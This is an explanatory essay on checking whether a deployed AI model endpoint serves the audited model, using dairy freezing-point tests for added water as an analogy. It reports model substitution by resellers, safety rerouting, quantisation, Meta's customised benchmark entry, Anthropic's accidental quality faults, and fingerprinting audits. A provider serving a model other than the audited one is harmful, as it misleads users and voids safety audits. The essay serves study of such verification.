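# Checking that a deployed AI model is the audited one with a single cheap test and a fixed limit, as dairies check milk for added water

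## How can a deployed AI model differ from the one that was audited?

An auditor examines what one particular AI model can do and how it behaves, such as how readily it helps with dangerous requests or how often it gets a medical question wrong. Users later send their questions to an *endpoint*, an internet address that returns a model's answers, and nothing in those answers proves that they came from the audited model. The audit's findings apply to those users only if the endpoint's operator serves the audited model, so a law that relies on the audit also depends on the operator doing so.

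Milk freezes a little below 0 °C, and added water moves its freezing point closer to zero. Dairies measure the freezing point and compare it with a fixed limit, without analysing what else is in the milk. Whether an equally cheap test could work for a deployed AI model depends first on how that model can differ from the audited one.

### Models, endpoints and tests

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the developer trains the model further. The program adds one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one according to these *next-token probabilities*, and adds it to the text. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token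 with probability 0.9 has a *log-probability* of about −0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.6. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The output can change while the weights stay the same. One setting that affects it is the *temperature*, T. The model gives each token i a raw score z_i, and the probability of that token is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens. Near T = 0, the model picks the top-scoring token nearly every time. At higher temperatures, unlikely tokens become more probable, and the same question gets different answers on different runs. One odd answer is therefore no evidence of a swap, and an auditor needs to analyze many answers statistically. The output also depends on the *system prompt*, which is text the operator puts before the user's message, usually out of the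 user's sight, to set the model's role, tone and rules.

Programs reach a model through an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed format in which they send a prompt, a model name and settings such as the temperature, and receive text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. The *provider* is whoever runs the endpoint. That can be the developer, a cloud company hosting weights that the developer has published, or a *reseller*, who charges the customer and is supposed to forward the request to somebody else's endpoint.

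Large models are expensive to run, partly because their weights take up so much memory. *Quantisation* reduces this by storing each weight with fewer bits. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which need about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8. The rounding shifts the next-token probabilities slightly, which is hard to see in text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing.

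A test compares an endpoint's answers with the *reference*, which is the genuine model or measurements taken from it. The *false-alarm rate* is the chance that an honest endpoint fails. If the rate is 5%, about five in a hundred honest endpoints will fail. *Power* is the chance that the test flags a given substitution, and it varies with the substitution. For example, a test that nearly always detects a model a tenth the size may rarely detect quantisation.

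The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four open models this question 500 times each. At best, the answers identified the model family and developer, and direct questions about size or quantisation got correct answers less than 5% of the time. When the researchers added a system prompt containing "You are LLaMA", models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba identified themselves correctly much less often, though they occasionally contradicted the prompt. Many APIs also return a model name in a separate field of the response. This helps prevent confusion but doesn't protect against a dishonest provider, because the provider fills in the field.

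### Four kinds of difference

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a doctored endpoint as a mixture. If P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model and R that of some other model, the endpoint serves

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where ε is the substituted share, the fraction of requests that the other model answers. With ε = 1 this is full substitution. With ε between 0 and 1 it is dilution, the case closest to watered milk. Two further cases need no second model in the mix, because P itself changes: the provider alters the weights and keeps the name, or something in the serving machinery breaks.

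The deployed model can be a different model altogether. A reseller can charge for a flagship model, answer with a small open one, and keep nearly all of what customers pay. Developers also substitute models openly when they retire old ones. According to The AI Downside's blog post *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek was to answer every request for its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September 2026. It was to charge Flash's price, roughly a third of V4 Pro's for output, so presumably it gained by no longer having to run the larger model. Customers who had tested their products on V4 Pro would get another model without changing any code. Although this deceived nobody, an audit of V4 Pro would no longer describe the model served under that name.

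Dilution saves a cheat less money than full substitution and is harder to catch. It can also start innocently, when a provider moves requests off an overloaded model. In the documented cases of 2026, the motive was safety. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers over requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and reroutes any flagged as a possible cyberattack to the less capable GPT-5.2. The user gets a notice in the product, and the response log includes the name of the model that answered. In February 2026 users complained in a forum thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, and one posted such a log. Ordinary development work triggers the classifier fairly often, and after repeated flags OpenAI may reroute all of an account's requests, which amounts to full substitution for that customer. Anthropic's Fable 5 similarly passes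 sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026).

The provider gains protection against misuse here, but users whose legitimate requests look like misuse are worse off. ε is awkward to measure because it has no single value. An auditor who sends harmless questions sees a share of zero, while a security firm on the same endpoint may see a share near one.

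A deployed model can have the same name as the audited one but different weights, because it has been either quantised or trained further. Quantisation cuts the cost of serving a model, which benefits whoever pays for the hardware. It need not be secret. OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among many hosts, allows quantised versions by default and leaves it to customers to switch them off, 商傳媒 reports. With further training, a developer may update a model silently or tune a version of it for one purpose.

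In April 2025, Meta submitted a special version of a model for testing and released a different one. The test was LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, its announcement cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat" version. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the Llama 4 documents, classes this figure as marketing and keeps it apart from the benchmark results in the model's documentation. LMArena then stated, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised to please human voters. The rules had not forbidden custom versions, and the entry's name did contain the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, but Meta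 had not given notice that the score did not belong to the downloadable model. LMArena added the released version to the ranking, where it placed below rivals that were months old, Neowin reported. The higher score gave Meta a better launch, but anyone who chose Maverick because of it was relying on a test of a different version.

Accidental degradation is the best documented of the four, perhaps because nobody gains from it. Between August and early September 2025, three faults made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse. One of them sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that accepted longer inputs. It began on 5 August with about 0.8% of requests, according to a digest of McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's technical account. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it much worse, and in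 the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Users who had been sent to a wrong server tended to return to it, and about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Meanwhile, a misconfiguration on one type of chip gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. A compiler bug also sometimes excluded the most probable token from the choice, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. None of these faults changed the weights. Anthropic states in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it never degrades quality on purpose. It had full access to its own servers, but its standard tests missed a fault in up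 to a sixth of the traffic to one model. Willison (2025) quotes the company's technical account: "The evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

Much the same happened again in the spring of 2026, in a form that blurs the line between accident and choice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

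- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before it answers) from high to medium, because the long waits made the program look frozen.
- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, and the model kept forgetting why it was doing what it was doing.
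- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. As in 2025, its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. The API was unaffected throughout, so a test that queried it would have correctly passed while people using the product got worse work from the same model.

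Zhang, Zhang and Qin leave changes of temperature and reasoning effort out of their audit because a gateway that bills by the token makes no extra profit from them. That is reasonable for catching cheats, but less so for checking whether a safety audit still holds, since shorter reasoning or an extra line in the system prompt can change how a model behaves even when nobody profits.

### How common substitution is among resellers

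The available counts cover resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which are services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 through undocumented routes, often to customers in countries where the developer does not sell. Among 2,113 papers with public code accepted at two conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that called a language-model API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then traced the shadow APIs' addresses through other public code and found 17 services, which 187 papers had used.

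They audited three of the 17 services, chosen for popularity, public access and range of models, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends an endpoint a set of questions and finds the known model that its answers most resemble. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it. On two of the services, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, and one of them charged the full official price for GPT-5.

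In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers resembled those of a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A service can profit from this kind of swap too. One charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash and seemed to be serving 2.5 Flash. But errors by the fingerprinting tool could also produce such mismatches.

The reliability of the 45.83% figure therefore depends on the tool's false-alarm rate, and the two available measurements of that rate differ widely. In a controlled trial with endpoints of known identity, Zhang and colleagues got false alarms in 3% of decisions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, and five failed. Among 24 honest endpoints, a 3% rate would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, while a rate of five in 16 would produce seven or eight. The groups gave the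 tool different lists of known models, so neither rate applies exactly to the field audit. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons with the official APIs. This supports the view that much was wrong at these services, but it doesn't show how much of it was substitution.

All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical examination questions was about 37% on these services, compared with 83.82% on the official API. The researchers conjecture that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, counting only the endpoints that serve the wrong model understates how many give customers something much worse than they paid for.

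Fang and colleagues audited eleven anonymized reseller platforms, testing whichever of six models each platform offered. Their method counts how often an endpoint disagrees with the genuine model's answers to obscure factual questions. It flagged 12 of 42 endpoints across all eleven platforms, including 7 of 28 on the six platforms reported in detail. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude models, the most expensive models tested, while GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed on every platform that sold them. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a lower and a higher price; the cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive one on one. One would expect this pattern if resellers substitute other models where doing so saves them the most money, but the researchers claim only that the flagged endpoints are inconsistent with the genuine model, and leave the cause open.

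A quarter and just under a half are both high, but neither is an estimate of the rate for the whole market. One audit covered three services and the other eleven, while Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a count of 428 commodity routers for language models. Zhang and colleagues decline to extend their result even to the 14 shadow APIs they identified but did not test.

The figures are even weaker evidence about developers. Zhang and colleagues excluded developers' own endpoints and documented cloud channels, such as Microsoft's Azure, from their search and used the official APIs as their reference. Fang and colleagues also took their reference answers from developers and established hosts such as Amazon and Google. Such comparisons can show that a reseller departs from the official endpoint, but not whether that endpoint still serves the audited model.

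## How does the freezing point of milk reveal added water?

A dairy has no certified original to compare a farm's milk with either, because the only milk it can get from the farm comes out of the farm's tank. It can still detect added water because genuine milk from nearly every cow freezes at about the same temperature, slightly more than half a degree below 0 °C. The *freezing-point depression* (FPD) is how far below zero the milk freezes, in thousandths of a degree (m°C), so milk that freezes at −0.525 °C has an FPD of 525 m°C. Adding water makes the FPD smaller.

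### Why milk freezes below 0 °C

Where ice touches water, molecules continually escape from the ice while others freeze onto it. In pure water, the two rates are equal at 0 °C. A dissolved substance stays in the liquid and dilutes the water, so fewer water molecules freeze onto the ice each second while just as many escape, and the ice melts at 0 °C. Cooling slows the escape until the two rates are equal again, below 0 °C.

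The size of the effect depends on the number of dissolved particles and hardly at all on what they are. Chemists count them in milliosmoles per kilogram of water (mOsmol/kg), one milliosmole being about 6 × 10²⁰ particles. At the concentrations found in milk,

FPD in m°C ≈ 1.86 × concentration in mOsmol/kg.

Sugar and salt show how little the kind of particle matters. According to ISO's *Milk* (1987), an older edition of the international standard for the test, a solution with 70 grams of table sugar per litre has an FPD of 407 m°C. A solution with just under 7 grams of salt per litre has almost exactly the same FPD. Salt does as much with a tenth of the weight because its units are far lighter than sugar molecules and each splits into two particles in water. (It follows that a cheat could add something soluble along with the water.)

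In milk, most of the particles are lactose (milk sugar) and salts. *The analysis of relationships between chemical composition, physical, technological and health indicators* (Hanuš, Frelich and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier work in which lactose accounts for 53.8% of the freezing point depression (FPD), and potassium, chloride and sodium together for another 30%. Fat contributes almost nothing because it floats in undissolved globules, each of which counts as one particle despite containing a huge number of molecules. In Eurofins' laboratory measurements, *Cream Freeze Point Results* (2026), even cream with 36 to 42% fat had an FPD of 537 to 544 m°C, which is within the usual range for milk.

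The total concentration of particles in milk stays nearly constant because milk is in osmotic balance with the cow's blood. Water moves between the two until their concentrations match. WikiVet's *Milk Composition and Biosynthesis* explains that udder cells make lactose inside a compartment whose membrane lactose cannot cross, and water flows in after it. A cow that makes more lactose therefore produces more milk, with much the same concentration of particles. The University of Guelph's *Dairy Chemistry and Physics* adds that sodium, potassium and chloride fall when lactose rises, which keeps the total steady. The cow's body also regulates the concentration of its blood closely, and that concentration differs little from one cow to another.

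Water that enters the milk after it leaves the udder is not subject to this regulation. No more lactose or salt enters to balance it, so the FPD shrinks.

### How laboratories measure it

Milk can stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point, and the standard instrument, a *cryoscope*, uses this. In the reference method, set out in ISO's *Milk — Determination of freezing point* (2009), the cryoscope chills a small tube of milk to −3 °C and then triggers freezing, for example by making a stirring wire strike the glass. The ice crystals release heat as they form, so the temperature jumps to the freezing point and stays there. The cryoscope takes its reading on this plateau, once the temperature has risen by no more than 0.5 m°C in 20 seconds. The laboratory calibrates the cryoscope beforehand with two salt solutions of known freezing points.

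Some cheaper instruments read the temperature at a fixed time after freezing starts. ISO allows them for routine screening but not as the reference method, because some milks take longer to reach the plateau. Even with the reference method, two laboratories testing identical milk can differ by up to 6 m°C, according to the 1987 edition, and 1% added water changes the freezing point by about the same amount.

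Dairy laboratories test most milk with infrared analysers instead of cryoscopes. These analysers shine light through a sample and calculate its fat, protein and lactose from the wavelengths it absorbs. One such machine measures 17 properties in six seconds, according to its distributor's page, DKSH's *The MilkoScan™ FT3*. The analysers also estimate the milk's freezing point, without freezing it, from their other measurements (some also use the milk's electrical conductivity). The calibration for this estimate relies on milks already tested in a cryoscope.

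Infrared spectroscopy works well for estimating the freezing point of ordinary cows' milk. *Milk freezing point determination with infrared spectroscopy and thermistor cryoscopy method* reports an average gap of 3.43 m°C between the two methods and concludes that infrared is good enough for screening. The infrared estimate can be inaccurate for unfamiliar milk. In *Some Variation Factors of Freezing Point in Camel Milk*, readings from an analyser calibrated on 161 samples of cows' milk differed substantially from those of the reference method, probably because the analyser had not been calibrated for camels' milk.

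The largest body of data comes from infrared measurements. Otwinowska-Mindur and Ptak (2018), in *Effects of lactation number, milk yield and milk composition on freezing point*, analysed about 3.07 million samples from individual Polish cows. Average FPD differed by only 0.6 m°C between the samples lowest and highest in fat, but by 13 m°C between those lowest and highest in lactose. This fits the chemistry, but an infrared analyser calculates both lactose and FPD from the same absorbed light, so part of the link with lactose may come from the calibration.

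Older figures need one more correction. Julius Hortvet, whose cryoscope became the standard in the 1920s, calibrated it with sugar solutions to which he assigned FPDs of 422 and 621 m°C. The true values are about 407 and 600. Readings on his scale are therefore about 3.5% too large, and multiplying them by 0.9656 converts them to Celsius. For example, an FPD of 530 on the Hortvet scale is 512 in true m°C. Mixing up the scales can make milk with no added water appear to contain about 3%.

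### From freezing point to added water

If a tenth of a mixture is added water, the milk's particles are about a tenth less concentrated, and the FPD is about a tenth smaller. This gives the usual formula:

added water = (reference FPD − observed FPD) / reference FPD.

The reference FPD is that of the milk before anyone added water. Kasapidou, Stergioudi and colleagues (2023) use 525 m°C in *Effect of Farming System and Season on Proximate Composition, Fatty Acid Profile*. With this reference, the formula gives (525 − 504) / 525 = 0.04, or 4% added water, for milk with an FPD of 504 m°C. If the observed FPD is larger than the reference, the result is negative, and Kasapidou and colleagues count it as zero.

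In *Freezing point osmometry of milk to determine the additional water content*, Büttel, Fuchs and Holz (2008) added known amounts of water to shop milk from 12 packages. They used an osmometer, which measures the freezing point and converts it into a concentration of particles. The undiluted milk averaged 271 mOsmol/kg. The average fell to 242 with a nominal 10% of added water and to 129 with 50%. The formula gives 10.7% and 52.4% added water for these averages.

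All three researchers worked for Knauer, the company that makes the osmometer, but their results look sound. The volumes printed for the 10% mixture, 4.6 ml of milk and 0.4 ml of water, come to 8%, but the measurements suggest that it did contain about 10%. Milk is only about 87% water, and added water dilutes just that part. Allowing for this and for milk's density, one would expect about 241 mOsmol/kg at 10% added water, 247 at 8% and 128 at 50%. The measured averages were 242 for the 10% mixture and 129 for the 50% mixture.

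The formula slightly overestimates added water because it treats milk as if it were all water. Hanuš and colleagues present an earlier dilution experiment in which each 1% of water reduced the FPD by 5.9 m°C, whereas the formula implies 5.2 m°C for that milk. The error is larger in cream, because fat takes up far more of the volume. Adding 4% water to the creams that Eurofins tested reduced the FPD by 34 to 39 m°C, from which the formula calculates 6 to 7% added water.

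Usually, though, the choice of reference matters more. Büttel and colleagues tested the same milk before diluting it, so they knew the right reference. The undiluted milk had an average FPD of only about 503 m°C, which they attributed to using packaged shop milk. A test against a reference of 525 m°C would have shown about 4% added water even before the researchers diluted it.

A dairy rarely knows what FPD a particular delivery would have had without added water. Hanuš and colleagues sampled two Czech herds, taking care that no water got in, and found average FPDs of 532 m°C in one and 520 m°C in the other. Milk with an FPD of 504 m°C would contain 5.3% added water if it came from the first herd and 3.1% if it came from the second. The reference method, ISO 5764, covers only the measurement of the freezing point. According to the standard, the result can help estimate added water, but calculating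 the amount is outside its scope because genuine milk varies by day and season.

### Why dairies chose this property

Water dilutes everything in milk, so in principle a dairy could detect added water by measuring almost any constituent, such as *solids-not-fat*, the protein, lactose and minerals left after removing the water and fat. *Variation in the Freezing Point of Genuine Farm Milks in Queensland* (Tucker, 1963) compared solids-not-fat with freezing point in five herds over about 16 months, with observers at the milkings to make sure no water got in.

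Freezing point depression (FPD) is a better test for added water than solids-not-fat because it varies about a third as much in genuine milk and responds to water at least as strongly. In single cows' milk, the standard deviation of the FPD was 1.35% of the average in the morning and 1.59% in the evening, compared with 4.52% and 4.66% for solids-not-fat. Adding 3% water reduces both properties by roughly 3%. That is about two standard deviations of the FPD, but only two thirds of a standard deviation of solids-not-fat, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between cows.

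Pooling milk reduces the variation further. Tucker's FPDs are probably on the old scale, since their average of 548 m°C equals the one that Hortvet published in 1921, but this doesn't affect the comparison:

| Milk tested | Samples | Range of FPD (m°C, probably Hortvet scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Single cows | 1,156 | 509–578 |
| One herd, one milking | 365 | 527–570 |
| One herd, morning and evening milk together | 254 | 536–560 |

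Mixing the milk of many cows averages out the differences between them, but cows in a herd share the same weather, feed and water, and the FPD of their milk tends to vary together. In February, 88% of the cows in two herds had a larger FPD in the evening than in the morning, while in September 69% had a smaller one in the evening. Adding more cows from the same milking would not remove this shift. Combining the morning and evening milk removes some of it, and Tucker thought that milk combined this way was unlikely to have an FPD below 535 m°C.

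### What makes genuine milk vary

Breed has a small effect. When Tucker compared cows of different breeds in the same herd, in the same month and at the same stage of *lactation* (the period after calving when a cow gives milk), their average FPDs differed by about 2 m°C. The two Czech herds differed by 12 m°C. One was Holstein and the other Czech Fleckvieh, but they also had different feed and housing, so breed may explain only a small part of the gap.

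Feed and drinking water can matter more. The University of Guelph's *Physical Properties of Milk* names the herd's nutrition and access to water as the most important things to know when interpreting a result. Underfeeding makes the FPD smaller. A cow that drinks a large amount at once temporarily dilutes her blood and therefore her milk, so the FPD can drop substantially even if no one has added water to the milk. Water can also get into the milk by accident, mostly as rinse water left in the milking equipment or as condensation. Hanuš and colleagues say that practically all machine-milked deliveries contain some.

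The seasonal pattern depends on the place. Kasapidou and colleagues bought nine brands of Greek milk every month for a year and found smaller FPDs in spring and summer. They suggest that changes in feed and hot weather may be causes, and that farmers may also add water when yields fall. They can't tell these explanations apart, because they calculated "added water" from the FPD itself.

In Queensland the FPD was smallest in winter. Milk from single cows averaged more than 550 m°C from December to May but only 541 in July and August, a drop equivalent to almost 2% added water. In official records for the previous three years, over 90% of added-water cases fell between June and October. Tucker thought deliberate watering was most likely in those months because milk was scarce, which gave farmers a reason to add water. But the FPD of genuine milk was also closest to that of watered milk at that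 time of year, and Tucker warned that the percentages of added water calculated in such cases were probably too high.

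## How is the limit for milk set, and why did Britain change it?

Regulation 1308/2013, an EU law that Britain kept after leaving, requires drinking milk to have a freezing point "close to the average freezing point for raw milk" in its area of origin, but it gives no number. Someone therefore has to measure that average, decide how far below average the FPD may fall, and check periodically whether the average has changed. In Britain, dairy companies do this through their trade association, Dairy UK, and their current rules are in its *Interpretation of Freezing Point Depression in Milk* (2021).

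Neighbouring countries have chosen different limits. In 2020 Switzerland used 520 m°C, Germany and Italy 515, and Austria 511, according to *Abklärungen zum Kriterium "Gefrierpunkt" der Milchprüfung* (Technische Arbeitsgruppe Milchprüfung, 2020), a report by the Swiss dairy industry's working group on milk testing. The gap between the Swiss and Austrian limits is equivalent to 1.7% added water. Germany's federal ordinance on raw milk, *Verordnung zur Förderung der Güte von Rohmilch* (Bundesministerium für Ernährung und Landwirtschaft, 2021), requires dairies to test each farm's milk at least once a month but sets no limit for the result. The figure of 515 appears in a supplementary ordinance in the UN's FAOLEX database, apparently from one of the German states. Under that ordinance, a small FPD is grounds for suspicion only if the milk also contains less than 8.4% solids-not-fat.

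### The 1977 survey

Britain's old limit came from a 1977 survey. In each quarter of that year, surveyors took milk from 100 herds in England and Wales and supervised the milkings to make sure no water got in. The average FPD was 521.6 m°C, with a standard deviation of just over 4.

The standard treated the FPD of genuine milk as normally distributed (a bell curve) and set three *action points* at 514, 509 and 504 m°C, which are two, three and four standard deviations below the average. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of genuine samples fall below the first, 0.14% below the second and 0.003% below the third. A lower limit therefore flags fewer honest farmers, but it lets more water through. Milk of average FPD could contain 1.5% added water before it reached 514, 2.4% before 509 and 3.4% before 504.

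The industry chose 509 and stopped accepting milk below it. The British Standards Institution's *Methods for determination of the freezing-point depression of milk* (1988) contained the action points. The institution reviewed and confirmed that document in 2011, when the survey was 34 years old.

### Why 509 stopped working

National Milk Laboratories (NML) tests the milk of nearly every dairy farm in Great Britain. In a study for Dairy UK, the University of Reading analysed 16 million of these results, dated August 2006 to December 2020. Over that period the average freezing point depression (FPD) fell from 521 to 516 m°C, and from 2014 it fell by 0.41 m°C a year.

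A drop of 5 m°C is small, but it is more than one standard deviation. If genuine milk had changed by that much, the false-alarm rate at 509 would have risen from 0.14% to between 2% and 3%. In 2020, 5.5% of samples, or about 80,000, were below 509. Nick Taylor, who wrote the Reading study, found it "somewhat bizarre" to judge modern milk by 400 samples from 1977.

The laboratory must also run a second test after each low reading. NML screens all samples with an infrared analyser and retests those below 509 with a cryoscope. Dairies in New Zealand use the same sequence, according to Farm Source's *Understanding Freezing Point Downgrades*. When NML compared the two methods on 719 samples, the infrared estimate was typically off by about 2.4 m°C. Milk with a true FPD of 507 therefore had roughly a one-in-five chance of passing the infrared screen.

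The cryoscope measures FPD more accurately than the analyser, so it can correct a misreading, but it can't show why a sample's FPD is low. Milk with no added water will therefore fail both tests if its FPD really is below the limit. As the average FPD fell, this was likely to happen more often.

### How the 2021 revision arrived at 505

Dairy UK kept the old rule of three standard deviations and applied it to newer data. The difficulty was that NML's results come from ordinary deliveries, and some of those contain added water. A few heavily watered samples hardly change the average, but they inflate the standard deviation, which pushes the limit down and makes the test more lenient. The revision dealt with this in four steps:

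1. Take all results between 450 and 550 m°C from 2018 to 2020, about 4.45 million of them. Their average is 516.3 and their standard deviation 4.92.
2. Subtract two standard deviations from the average, which gives 506.5, and round up. Discard every result below 507, or 2.7% of the total.
3. Calculate the average and standard deviation again from the remaining results. They are now 516.7 and 4.06.
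4. Subtract two, three and four of the new standard deviations from the new average and round up. The results are 509, 505 and 501.

The middle one became the new limit on 6 May 2021. Without the second step, it would have been 502.

Taylor calls the cut-off for discarding results "somewhat arbitrary", and it affects the outcome. Dairy UK gives the average and standard deviation of the 2020 samples for several possible cut-offs, from which one can work out the limit that each would have produced:

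| Results discarded | Share of samples | Average FPD (m°C) | Standard deviation | Limit, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 515.8 | 4.81 | 502 |
| Below 497 | 0.5% | 515.9 | 4.40 | 503 |
| Below 502 | 1.0% | 516.0 | 4.21 | 504 |
| Below 507 | 3.1% | 516.3 | 3.89 | 505 |
| Below 509 | 5.5% | 516.5 | 3.68 | 506 |
| Below 511 | 10.4% | 516.9 | 3.40 | 507 |

The range from 502 to 507 is equivalent to about 1% added water. Taylor chose 507 as the cut-off because, judged by eye, it allowed a bell curve to fit the main body of the data best. This seems reasonable, though it excludes some genuine milk. On the bell curve from step 3, about 0.6% of genuine samples would fall below 507, so perhaps a quarter of the discarded results came from genuine milk. Correcting for their loss would move the unrounded limit from 504.5 to about 504.1, and both round up to 505.

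The choice of years mattered less. Dairy UK used three years of data so that one unusual year could not move the limit. AHDB's *Freezing point depression*, guidance from a British farming levy board, says the hot, dry summer of 2018 caused particular problems with FPD. However, the 2020 data alone also give 505.

Dairy UK promised to review the average and standard deviation every year. The limit seems not to have changed since. NFU's *Freezing point depression in milk* (2021), a page for farmers that the National Farmers' Union updated in June 2026, still gives 505. If the average had kept falling by 0.41 m°C a year, the same four steps would now give about 503. Either the decline has slowed or the limit is becoming stricter again without anyone having decided to tighten it.

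### How much water gets through, and how many honest farmers fail

By the usual formula, milk with the average FPD of 516.7 m°C can contain (516.7 − 505) / 516.7 = 2.3% added water before its FPD falls to the limit. The old limit allowed 2.4% in the average milk of 1977, so the revision left the test about as strict as it was originally. Farmers whose milk has a larger FPD can add more water and still pass. Milk that starts at 525 m°C can contain 3.8% added water, or 380 litres in a 10,000-litre delivery, while milk that starts at 507 m°C reaches the limit at only 0.4%.

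These percentages are slightly too high because the formula overestimates added water. Tucker (1964) found that 10% added water reduced the FPD by 11%. On that basis, the true allowances are about 2.0% for average milk and 3.4% for milk with an FPD of 525.

NML tested 1.45 million samples in 2020. At a false-alarm rate of 0.14%, about 2,000 of them, or roughly 40 a week, would have failed even if none had contained added water. The actual number below 505 was much higher. On the infrared readings, 1.0% of samples were below 502 and 3.1% were below 507, so between 14,500 and 45,000 must have been below 505. The chance variation described by the bell curve would therefore explain at most about one failure in seven.

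Added water didn't necessarily cause all the other failures. Genuine milk may have more very low values than a bell curve predicts, for instance when thirsty cows drink a lot just before milking. In *Gefrierpunkt*, Sandmeier, an adviser at a Swiss cantonal farm centre, attributes about 80% of cases in which the FPD gets smaller to the milk's own dissolved solids. If that is even roughly right, the real false-alarm rate is well above 0.14%.

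The same farms also fail repeatedly. The Swiss working group's report includes four and a half years of results from 22,231 farms. Thomas Berger and Ueli Bütikofer, of the federal institute Agroscope, applied a limit to these results that about 1.4% of farms would fail in a given month. If failures were random, about half of the farms would have failed at least once, but 82% never failed, and 16 farms failed in more than 30 of the 54 months. Those 16 may have leaking equipment, a dishonest owner or cows whose milk naturally has a small FPD. Retesting the milk in the tank would not distinguish between these causes.

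### Had the milk changed, or had more water got in?

Nobody watched the milkings for the revision, as the 1977 surveyors had. Dairy UK acknowledges that it assumed the decline was natural. Two years later, the Scottish government's advisers to farmers still had "no known explanation" for it (Farm Advisory Service, *Understanding Freezing Point Depression*, 2023).

Discarding the lowest results removes much of the heavily watered milk, but it doesn't correct for a small amount of water added to all the milk. An extra 1% of water on every farm would reduce the average FPD by about 5 m°C, which equals the entire decline since 2006. The revision would then have treated that water as normal.

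Widespread fraud seems an unlikely explanation. If a minority of farmers had started to cheat, their samples would have stretched the lower end of the distribution. Instead, the main body of results moved down and kept about the same spread as in 1977. Dairy UK's members also buy the milk, so they would lose money by setting a limit that let more water through, though they lose money on rejected tankers too.

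Accidental water is harder to rule out. Besides rinse water and condensation, AHDB lists leaks in the plate coolers that chill the milk. Most farms have such equipment, so a general change in it could shift the whole distribution. The 1977 survey found that milk in the farms' tanks had a slightly smaller FPD than the supervised milk, and concluded that some water had got in. Dairy UK accepts that practically all of NML's samples may contain a little. The shift could also be natural, caused by changes in the cows and the weather. In NFU's *New industry standard for freezing point in milk*, the chairman of the union's dairy board welcomed the new limit as recognising both, but neither he nor Dairy UK gives a measurement of how much these changes contributed.

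Swiss farmers had the same problem in a more extreme form. Their buyers took two readings a month and marked a farm down if the worse one was below 520 m°C. The share of farms marked down rose from 4.5% in March 2019 to 55.6% a year later, because the median of these worse readings had fallen from 528 to 520, exactly the limit. The working group found no errors in the laboratory or the data transfer, and nothing in the feed data to explain the change. Berger and Bütikofer wrote that most of the affected farms had not watered their milk. This is plausible, since half the country's farmers are unlikely to have begun watering within a year, but they had no supervised samples to confirm this either.

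They proposed a limit that would change every month, set 9 m°C below the FPD that three quarters of farms reach or exceed in that month. In the past data, between 1.1% and 2.0% of farms would have failed this limit each month, compared with between 0.7% and 12.6% for a fixed limit of 515. The monthly limit removes the effect of seasons and bad years, but if every farm added a small amount of water, the limit would fall too and the water would go unnoticed. Britain's three-year average has the same weakness but adjusts more slowly, which leaves more time to notice a sudden change and look for its cause.

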